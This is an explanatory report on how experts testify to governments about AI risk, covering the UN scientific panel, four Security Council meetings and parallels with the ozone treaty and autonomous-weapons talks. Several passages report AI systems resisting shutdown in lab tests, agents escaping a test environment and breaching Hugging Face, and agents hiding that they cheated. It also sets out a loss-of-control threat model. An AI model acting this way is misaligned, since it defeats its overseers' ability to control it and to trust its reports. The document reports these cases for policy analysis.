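# Expert Testimony on the Risks of AI in International Policymaking

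## What is expert testimony to international policymakers?

On 1 July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI), a group of 40 scientists and other experts, released a report that the United Nations sent to every member state. The panel (2026) warned that the "rapid, unchecked deployment" of AI at scale carries considerable risks, including harm to users' mental health, destructive use and difficulty in controlling the technology. It wrote the report to give governments shared evidence on AI's capabilities, benefits and dangers before their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva five days later, but left the choice of policy to them.

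Testimony here means a spoken or written statement of findings or judgement that an expert gives to policymakers in an official process. Most governments need this help because, as the UN panel found, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable AI models themselves.

"Expert" covers more than academics. When the UN Security Council met on AI in September 2026, it heard Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel. According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, the council also heard Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies build the systems under discussion.

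### The forms testimony takes

Experts reach governments mainly through spoken briefings, commissioned scientific assessments and public statements. Bengio has used all three, and his experience shows how much the form affects what an expert may say and what happens afterwards.

A briefing is a short speech to a body in session. At the Security Council, briefers are in practice invited by the member that wants the subject on the agenda, usually the one that holds the Council's monthly presidency. *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preview by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, described the September 2025 debate as the "signature event" of South Korea's presidency. South Korea wrote the concept note that set the topic. The expected briefers were the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, Bengio (by video link) and Yejin Choi,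 a computer scientist at Stanford University. Briefers are responsible for their own words, which the Council neither edits nor adopts. After a briefing, the Council may adopt a binding resolution, issue a formal statement or move to the next item.

In a commissioned scientific assessment, experts review existing research and set out what is known, disputed and unknown. Governments order the assessment in advance and in writing. The UN General Assembly ordered the UN panel's work in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025), which asks for one summary report a year and, when the panel sees a need, thematic briefs (short papers on pressing issues). The reports must be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, so the experts may describe evidence and the effects of options but may not tell governments which option to choose.

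In the disclaimer to its preliminary report, the UN panel took responsibility for the content and publication, and stated that the report does not represent the views of the United Nations or of any government. The panel claimed only "broad consensus" among its 40 members and did not ask each of them to endorse every point, so a government that quotes the report cannot assume that any particular member would defend the sentence it quotes. Governments can question the panel, discuss its findings and use them in negotiations, but the resolution does not oblige them to act.

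Bengio also chairs a separate assessment, now called the International AI Safety Report. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, he explained that its mandate came from 30 countries and representatives of the European Union and the UN, who met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023.

Experts can publish a statement without being invited to. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit organisation, published an open letter signed by Bengio and many other researchers. The signatories asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Signatories of an open letter are responsible for its content and can recommend whatever they like, but no procedure requires governments to reply.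 An open letter is a borderline case of testimony because it enters an official process only if an official introduces it.

The same person can move between these roles within minutes. At the launch of the preliminary report, reporters pressed Bengio and his co-chair, the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, to say what governments should do. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to supply evidence. He added that he and Ressa both take part in policy debates outside the panel. Asked what would follow if governments did nothing, Ressa said that one would then have to "bring it to the people". She qualified the remark: "This is me speaking not as a panel chair." A listener who misses this distinction could mistake a personal opinion for a finding of the panel's 40 scientists.

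### No oath and no summons

The word "testimony" suggests a witness who has to appear and tell the truth. National legislatures can come close to enforcing both. A committee of the US Congress can issue a subpoena, an order to attend or hand over documents, and can put a witness under oath. Defying the subpoena can lead to a charge of contempt, and lying can lead to prosecution. Many witnesses come willingly and some never take an oath, but the committee has the power to require both.

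UN bodies have no comparable power over the experts who brief them. Rule 39 of the Security Council's provisional rules of procedure allows the Council to invite people it considers competent to supply information. They can decline, and they do not speak under oath if they accept. The UN General Assembly gave its AI panel no power to summon anyone either. The panel may "consult informally with external experts", but the resolution gives it no right to demand documents from a company.

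This matters more for AI than for many other subjects because private firms hold much of the evidence. The UN panel noted that, apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. An executive who briefs the Council can likewise choose what to leave out, and diplomats cannot force them to disclose the rest.

The UN Charter requires member states to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and the Council has sometimes used this authority to reach individuals through their governments. In 2005 it required Syria to make officials available to a UN commission investigating the killing of Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon. In principle, the Council could require a state to obtain information from an AI company on its territory. But any of the five permanent members could veto this, and they include the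 United States and China, where companies develop almost all the leading models.

National hearings can fill part of the gap. The UN panel drew on testimony to the US Congress by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide when it discussed chatbots that flatter and encourage vulnerable users.

### The bodies that receive it

Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly created the UN panel, appointed its members, and hears from its co-chairs up to twice a year. Its resolutions on matters such as AI are recommendations that no state has to follow. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the Assembly in September 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier.

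The Security Council has 15 members, and its decisions can bind every UN member. It has the main responsibility for international peace and security. In The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond human control*, a European diplomat argued that AI falls squarely within that mandate because interacting algorithms might one day trigger a war. Council members also host Arria-formula meetings, informal sessions where they can hear experts without taking decisions. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists two on AI, one in December 2023 on hate speech and disinformation and one in April 2025 on safe and trustworthy AI.

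The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that lasts at most two days. The UN panel presents its annual report there. The UN General Assembly set up the Dialogue for discussion, and the two co-chairs of each session write a summary of it. The second session, in New York in May 2027, will also include consultations among governments on "common understandings" about priorities. Those will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which member states first decided to create the panel. The UN panel plans to have its next annual report ready for that session.

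The Assembly limited both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI, so the UN's scientific assessment does not cover military ones. The Security Council has no such limit and regards military AI as within its remit. The United Nations summary of its September 2025 debate shows that the organisers invited states to discuss military applications as well.

AI summits are not part of this structure. They have no fixed membership or voting rule, and a host government, sometimes with a partner, chooses the theme and the guests. Britain held the Bletchley meeting in 2023, and France and India later hosted summits. A summit can commission work, as Bletchley did, or collect signatures for a declaration. Goldberg reported before the Bridgetown summit of November 2026 that the UN and Barbados did not intend to negotiate formal rules there. Guterres closed that meeting by calling on member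 states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

### Four terms in the testimony

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in early 2023 but stopped being one long ago. Anthropic's Mythos is a current example, and the UN panel's preliminary report includes a box about it.

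An AI agent is an AI system that plans, uses tools and acts towards a goal with little human supervision. In the "self-driving" laboratories that the UN panel described, for example, agents help run experiments to find new materials. A chatbot that only suggests an experiment to a chemist is not acting as an agent.

Misalignment is a conflict between the goal an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The UN panel reported that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Experimenters create such situations on purpose, so the results establish that the behaviour can occur but give little idea of how often it would in ordinary use.

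Loss of control means people have no reliable way to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. It differs from misalignment because operators may still be able to switch off a system that pursues the wrong goal. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could together cause loss of control: the system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to.

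Bengio's example came from the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said all three conditions had come together in a real system. People stopped the agents, so the incident is better evidence of how control can fail than of a lasting loss of control. The UN panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable.

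### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: Researchers, Bengio among them, signed the open letter that asked for a pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems.
- 18 July 2023: Britain chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI, as described in Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023).
- 2023: Guterres created a 39-member advisory body on AI for one year, according to The Straits Times.
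- November 2023: Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the assessment that became the International AI Safety Report.
- May 2024: Bengio and his contributors published the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024).
- 22 September 2024: The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact and with it the decision to create a scientific panel.
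- 19 December 2024: The United States convened the Security Council's second formal meeting on AI, which Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists as the Council's 9821st meeting.
- January 2025: The first full International AI Safety Report came out ahead of the summit in France, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* page.
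- 26 August 2025: The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, which established the UN panel and the Global Dialogue.
- 24 September 2025: South Korea held its open debate on AI in the Security Council.
- February 2026: The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members.
- 1 July 2026: The panel published its preliminary report.
- 6–7 July 2026: The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva.
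- 21 September 2026: The panel released its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach.
- 23 September 2026: France convened the Security Council meeting at which Altman, Amodei and Bengio spoke, as reported in The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.
- 20 November 2026: The UN's innovation library listed a further brief from the panel, the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.
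- 23 November 2026: Guterres addressed the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

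## How can testimony shape a decision among governments?

Experts have no vote in the bodies that hear them, so their testimony affects a decision only when a government or a negotiator uses it. This can happen in five main ways.

### Five routes into a decision

Experts can put a subject on the agenda. International bodies mostly discuss what their members propose, and a new finding gives a member something to propose. The American political scientist Peter Haas observed in his *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization* that a scientific report can act as a shock when it makes the news, because it catches the attention of the public and officials at the same time. A subject has to be on the agenda before members can negotiate over it, though putting it there does not commit them to a policy.

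Governments that distrust each other can also take their facts from the same experts. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces this process in nuclear arms control. Leaders in Washington and Moscow had no past nuclear war to learn from, so they depended on theories and models of how one might start. American specialists worked out the case for limiting weapons by agreement, and the idea spread to the Soviet side. The specialists belonged to several factions with some common ground, so they evidently did not need to agree on everything to have influence.

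Third, experts can help draft the agreement. Negotiators who want to limit something must define it and specify how much of it a state may have. For the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, scientists gave each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, which measures how much ozone one kilogram of it destroys compared with one kilogram of CFC-11, a common refrigerant. CFC-11 therefore scores 1.0, while CFC-113, a solvent, scores 0.8. A country that uses 100 tonnes of each has a total of (100 × 1.0) + (100 × 0.8) = 180. The treaty limits the total for each group of chemicals, so a government can choose which chemicals in a group to cut first.

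Assessments also help states that have no experts of their own, whose diplomats would otherwise have to rely on what larger powers or the industry tell them. The help can be indirect. Haas described how an expert group's ideas become established in one government or international organisation, whose officials then pass them on to other states. A country may therefore adopt a position that came from scientists it never consulted.

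Finally, a government may already know what it wants and need a public justification for it. Haas expected leaders to seek advice for this purpose, and noted that they can shift some of the blame to the experts if the policy goes wrong. Officials can also cite evidence to defend waiting. But Haas found that experts invited for political reasons sometimes win the argument and move policy towards goals that the leaders never intended. Influence is hard to measure in these cases because a minister who quotes a report may have made the decision before reading it.

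### Three theories of when governments listen

Haas's theory concerns epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. They need not be natural scientists. Haas argued that, unlike a lobby, an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined its beliefs about causes. In disputes over whaling, for example, he distinguished the scientists who study whales from the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners.

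According to Haas, leaders turn to such a group when they are uncertain, and often they notice their uncertainty only after a crisis. They may not know which policy serves their country or even which one will keep them in office. Experts can then explain what is happening, say who stands to win or lose, and rule out options that would not work. Their influence lasts longer if they get posts in ministries and international secretariats.

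The theory also predicts that advice will fail, and politics will settle the issue, when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into camps. Haas accepted that the distribution of power among states limits what any group of experts can achieve, and he claimed only that their advice can be influential, not that it is correct. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) criticised the research that followed for concentrating on scientists and on single cases. A single case can show how one group succeeded, but it gives little idea of how often such groups fail.

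Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, looked at the advice itself and at the institutions that produce it. They argued that advice is more likely to be effective if it has three qualities in the eyes of its users:

- Credibility: the evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate.
- Salience: the advice is relevant to the decision that the users face.
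- Legitimacy: the process was fair and took account of differing values and interests.

On this theory, a scientifically excellent report can have no effect because it answers a question nobody is deciding, or because half the governments negotiating had no part in it. The qualities can also conflict. If governments nominate the experts who write an assessment, they may trust it more, but scientists may suspect that the nominees were chosen for political reasons. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* therefore recommends institutions that translate between experts and officials and mediate their disputes. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* later applied much the same criteria to health advice.

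In *Self-Segregation of Scientists by Political Predispositions* (2006), the American political scientist Roger Pielke described an argument over whether global warming was making hurricanes worse. A free-market group promoted scientists who saw little connection, and an environmental group promoted scientists who saw a strong one. The scientists were taking part in a legitimate debate, but each political side could pick the experts it liked. Kerry Emanuel, a hurricane specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then brought together nine colleagues from both camps. In a joint statement that most of the press ignored, they agreed that the main hurricane problem for the United States was the growing number of people and buildings on vulnerable coasts, whether or not global warming was making hurricanes worse.

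Pielke's book *The Honest Broker* (2007) describes four roles for an expert, which he illustrated with a doctor and the parent of a feverish child. A pure scientist publishes a study of ibuprofen and does no more. A science arbiter answers the parent's factual questions about the drug. An issue advocate hands the parent a packet of it and says to use it. An honest broker explains the options, including waiting, and their possible results. Pielke warned most strongly against "stealth issue advocacy", in which an expert claims to present only the facts but uses them to steer the listener towards one choice.

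Which role works depends on how much people agree about values. In *Values* (2007), a chapter of the book, Pielke compared "tornado politics" with "abortion politics". People in the path of a tornado all want to survive, so a good forecast practically settles what they should do. No medical fact would settle a dispute about abortion in this way. Pielke therefore predicted that plain factual advice works where people share values and uncertainty is manageable. Otherwise, he thought experts should either advocate openly or set out the options. In a later essay, also titled *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he added that honest brokers are most useful when an issue is politically gridlocked or requires highly specialised knowledge.

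Haas and Pielke disagree about the effect of experts' values. For Haas, shared values hold an epistemic community together and motivate it to keep pressing governments. Pielke would see the same group as a danger to trust in science if it presented its preferred policy as a scientific finding. They could both be right, since a committed group may get the decision it wants but make governments more suspicious of it the next time.

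### The ozone layer

The ozone treaty is the most often cited success. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy ozone. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms, then gives that oxygen up in a second reaction, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light through, which causes skin cancer.

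The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but European governments resisted deep cuts. In March 1985 states signed the Vienna Convention, which promised research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Atmospheric models had not predicted such a loss. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal that industrial countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

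Pielke argued in Dialogue Earth that the historical record gives little support to any step in the common account of the ozone treaty, in which scientists reached certainty, the public demanded action, governments agreed on a treaty, and industry then invented substitutes. The dates support him on the first step, because researchers released the aircraft measurements that tied the Antarctic losses to chlorine only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. The ozone hole may still have worked as a shock of the kind Haas described, since a loss that nobody could explain gave governments a reason to worry about what else the models had missed.

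Historians disagree about how substitutes for CFCs helped secure the treaty. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) attributes the treaty's favourable balance of benefits and costs largely to "available or likely substitutes". Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations, gave a different order of events in a reply published by Grist (2011). He wrote that chemists could name candidate substitutes as soon as CFCs came under suspicion in 1974, but that companies proved them workable only after governments had decided on the 50 per cent cut, and did the work because the cut was coming. If Parson is right, negotiators in 1987 needed only a reasonable expectation of substitutes, not finished products.

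By then, industry's interests also favored regulation. DuPont, the American company that made more CFCs than any other, had scaled back its search for alternatives around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could supply alternatives within about five years if rules created a market. American producers had also lost most of their spray-can business at home, and an international limit would at least bind their European competitors as well. Legal Planet points out that the benefits were large enough for wealthy states to pay developing ones, through technology and other assistance, to stay out of CFC production.

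The treaty then gave scientists a permanent place in the process. It requires governments to review the limits at least every four years, and to convene expert panels before each review. One panel now covers the atmosphere, one covers the effects on health and the environment, and one covers technology and costs. The technology panel supplies much of what Cash and colleagues call salience, because it tells governments whether a particular industry can manage without a particular chemical. If governments fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough to tighten limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996.

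### Autonomous weapons

Scientists have advised governments on autonomous weapons for about as long as passed between the 1974 hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, but there is still no treaty on these weapons. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that many military drones fall outside this definition because a human operator chooses the target.

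The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members held their first informal meeting of experts on the subject in 2014 and set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts that began work in 2017. Most of the experts in this group are diplomats, lawyers and military officers who speak for their governments. Independent scientists attend as invited speakers or alongside campaign groups.

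At the 2014 meeting, the roboticists Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield disagreed about whether machines could obey the laws of war. Arkin argued that they might one day do so better than soldiers, who can act out of fear or revenge. Sharkey doubted that a machine could tell civilians from fighters, or judge whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave evidence in 2015 and wrote in *Nature* soon afterwards that states could deploy autonomous weapons within years. In 2017 he returned to Geneva for the screening of *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional advocacy film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt people down.

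On 4 September 2026 the governmental experts adopted their final report by consensus. The report contains elements for a possible international instrument and leaves the instrument's legal form open, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). In October 163 states backed a UN resolution that called for negotiations. The five states that voted against it were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

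The Convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a set of rules, and nearly 100 states wanted binding ones. But the Convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, and that delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on 21 November. The governmental experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

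Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". Max Tegmark, a machine-learning researcher at MIT and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, told reporters that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

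Lack of information does not explain the outcome well. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, which all campaign for a treaty, said in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that more than a decade of expert discussions had clarified the core issues. The governments that blocked a binding mandate had let the experts' elements pass by consensus in September. Testimony had helped to put the weapons on the agenda and to draft language for a treaty. It could not persuade states that expect a military advantage from these weapons to give them up, as Haas's theory would predict, because those states have little doubt about their interests.

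Another obstacle, in Pielke's theory, is disagreement about values. Some opponents of autonomous weapons object to their errors, which better engineering might reduce. Others, including the International Committee of the Red Cross, also hold that humans should never hand life-and-death decisions to machines. Testing a weapon's accuracy cannot settle that second objection, so governments would still face a choice about values even with more technical evidence.

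### What AI has in common with each

As in the ozone case, a few companies make the most advanced AI products, and an accident could harm people in the countries that make them as well as everyone else. The UN panel's annual reports give governments something like the regular assessments under the Montreal Protocol. Like the ozone hole, the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was a measured, real-world event that followed years of warnings based largely on theory and experiments.

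AI differs from ozone depletion in ways that make it more like autonomous weapons. The leading states expect economic and military gains from AI, and no safe substitute offers the same benefits, whereas new refrigerants could replace CFCs. Researchers disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Negotiators also lack a stable unit to write into a treaty. The nearest candidate is the amount of computation used to train a model, and the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, so such a threshold goes out of date, unlike the ozone-depleting potential of CFC-11.

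Governments' willingness to negotiate also depends on the risk. No government gains from an AI agent that its own operators cannot stop, so rival states have a shared interest in preventing one, much as they had in preventing skin cancer from ozone loss. But several governments would like to have an AI system that can break into foreign computer networks. Experts could describe both dangers equally well to the same diplomats and find them willing to negotiate over only the first.

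## What has the UN Security Council been told about AI?

The Security Council has held four formal meetings on AI, in July 2023, December 2024, September 2025 and September 2026. A senior politician from the country holding the presidency chaired each meeting, and the members made statements after the briefers had spoken. Guterres spoke alongside the outside experts at the first three.

### July 2023

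Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council on 18 July 2023 not to rely on companies like his own. *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (Lederer, 2023) reports his view that the few firms racing to sell AI could not guarantee the safety of systems that nobody yet understands and that are prone to "chaotic or unpredictable behavior". He called for work on developing tests of what the systems can do, how people might misuse them and where their safety flaws lie. Governments would struggle to write rules about dangerous capabilities without a way to measure them.

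According to The Millennium Project's *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*, Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, raised the longer-term possibility that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, could lead to human extinction. He proposed that the Council consider a working group on AI. The Millennium Project also complained that nobody in the debate distinguished between today's narrow systems, general AI and superintelligence. Diplomats could therefore agree that "AI" needed attention while thinking of different kinds of system.

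James Cleverly, Britain's foreign secretary, chaired the Security Council's first meeting on the risks of AI and predicted that AI would change every aspect of human life. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse" and that the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI.

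### December 2024

US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the second meeting, on 19 December 2024. The UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), the official transcript, begins with Guterres listing many dangers of AI. He was most alarmed by the prospect of AI in nuclear weapons systems. He also feared that fabricated images and recordings could set off diplomatic crises, and he asked states to restrict autonomous weapons by 2026 and to set up the UN's scientific panel quickly.

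Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, disagreed with much of this. He told the Council there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He said predictions of a flood of AI-generated disinformation had "clearly been overblown", and that current systems did not understand the physical world and could not "really reason or plan". He expected machines to surpass human intelligence eventually, but thought they would be built quite differently from current systems and that guardrails on their behaviour would keep them under human control.

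LeCun did worry that a handful of companies would control most of what people read and learn. His remedy was free, open-source foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt for particular uses. He asked governments to collect cultural material in every language, provide supercomputers in several regions so that many countries could train a common model, and harmonise their regulations so that they would not hold back open-source models. Meta, which gives away its Llama models, stood to benefit from such rules. LeCun said that people had downloaded Llama 650 million times since mid-2023 and published 85,000 models derived from it.

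His description of the technology is out of date, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could evidently plan. His forecast about control is harder to judge because it concerned future machines of a different design.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, agreed with LeCun that AI development was concentrated in too few companies and countries, but she wanted governments to correct this with public spending. She praised a US pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power and government data, and called for a similar programme worldwide. She also proposed a multilateral AI research institute, a network of research centres that would pool countries' resources and set norms for responsible development. She said that much remained unknown about the scale of the harm from disinformation, biased algorithms and the misuse of autonomous systems.

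Guterres told the Council that AI makes truth indistinguishable from lies, and LeCun said that such fears were exaggerated. Nobody asked either of them why their views differed. Blinken thanked LeCun for his "very thoughtful briefing" and gave the floor to Li. Speaking later for the United States, Blinken warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks, disinformation and the surveillance of dissidents.

### September 2025

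South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate on 24 September 2025, where states outside the Council could also speak. Guterres again asked for a treaty against autonomous weapons by 2026, a deadline that governments missed, and insisted that humans keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Bengio warned of misuse and of systems that people might fail to control, and urged governments to coordinate their safeguards. Yejin Choi of Stanford was more worried about access. She considered progress in AI too concentrated (UN News, 2025), and recommended investment in smaller, more adaptable models that more countries could afford to build.

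The replies in WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* show how differently governments understood the subject. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, hoped AI could give early warning of violence but feared it might also cause miscalculation and unintended escalation. Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, wanted the Council to govern AI as it had once met the challenge of nuclear weapons. Timothy Kabba, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, asked the Council to promote human control over military uses of AI.

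Other African leaders focused on dependence. Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, the president of Somalia, warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary rules for AI. Part of the problem for these governments was that they had too little AI and too little power over it. Choi's testimony addressed this more directly than Bengio's did.

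Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI. The United States had led the previous meeting nine months earlier, under President Joe Biden. The US position changed with the administration, and nothing the briefers told the Council in the meantime explains the change.

### September 2026: the briefers

France called the fourth meeting for 23 September 2026, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that it was the first to concentrate on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France argued that AI is a matter of international peace and security, and therefore the Council's business, because it makes it easier to acquire expertise in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that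 has both peaceful and harmful uses.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio, the first speaker, described AI agents escaping containment, launching coordinated cyberattacks and altering their answers to hide that they had cheated. "The dangers are real and imminent," he told the ambassadors. He acknowledged that many people regard the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour.

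He then turned to the companies whose chief executives were about to speak. He said they admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solution. They blamed competition, he said, but the race was "the product of choices" they had made themselves. Bengio also called for the licensing of frontier models, which would require developers to get official permission before building or releasing them.

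Licensing was Bengio's own proposal. In July he had declined to make recommendations as co-chair of the UN panel, but news reports of his briefing still called him its co-chair.

According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, Dario Amodei said that four years earlier Anthropic's model could barely write a line of code, but now it wrote most of the company's code and had solved famous open problems in mathematics. He thought another year or two of such progress, or perhaps less, would produce what he called a country of geniuses in a data centre.

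He named two risks. One was misuse, for example by terrorists who want to make biological weapons, and the other was losing control of the models. He considered both grave enough to concern the Security Council as well as ministries of economy and technology. He said that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole".

Amodei's requests were the most specific of the day. dpa-AFX (2026) reported that he wanted "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for common global standards for testing models, and for evaluation methods that keep pace with development. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) listed two more requests, for stronger verification systems and for international reporting of serious safety incidents.

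States could easily accept the proposed ban because the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already forbids them to develop biological weapons by any method. The ban would therefore change little unless it also placed duties on AI developers or added the compliance checks that the Convention lacks. Testing standards and incident reports would require more from governments and companies, and would give later negotiators better evidence.

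Sam Altman told the Council that AI could bring either a new Renaissance or an industrial revolution of "upheaval and disarray". He feared that systems might move faster than institutions and make decisions people no longer understand or control. He also warned against the concentration of power, and said that no person, company or country should be able to use the strongest models to impose its vision of the world on everyone else. He wanted accountable governments to shape standards for capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting. Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports that he recalled how rival countries had cooperated over powerful technologies before.

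Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as needed to make each release safe, but added that the risks were "bigger than any one company". Altman said OpenAI had already slowed its development on its own because of safety concerns. His example supports Bengio's claim that the companies have a choice, but it does not answer Amodei's point, because a company that slows down cannot control its competitors and may lose ground to them. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) observed that both men had called for a slower pace while continuing to advance their own technology.

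Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, drew three lessons from the July breach of his company's systems:

- Companies should be more open about AI incidents, and the international community needs stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing them.
- The biggest risk is unequal access to powerful AI. Attackers may have better tools than defenders, and a handful of companies or countries may hold far more of it than anyone else.
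- Descriptions of AI in human terms, and images from science fiction, frighten the public and lead to bad decisions.

The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported his example of unequal access, in which Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model to defend itself because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones.

Bengio and Delangue therefore accepted the same facts but drew nearly opposite conclusions. Bengio had told the Council that the agents' actions would be crimes "if committed by a human", which is close to the language Delangue objected to. Their remedies could also conflict. Licensing might keep a dangerous model away from attackers, but it might also stop developers from releasing an open model that a company under attack could use. Licensing only the strongest models would reduce this conflict if defenders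 could manage with weaker ones. In the Hugging Face case, a less restricted model was evidently enough.

### September 2026: the replies

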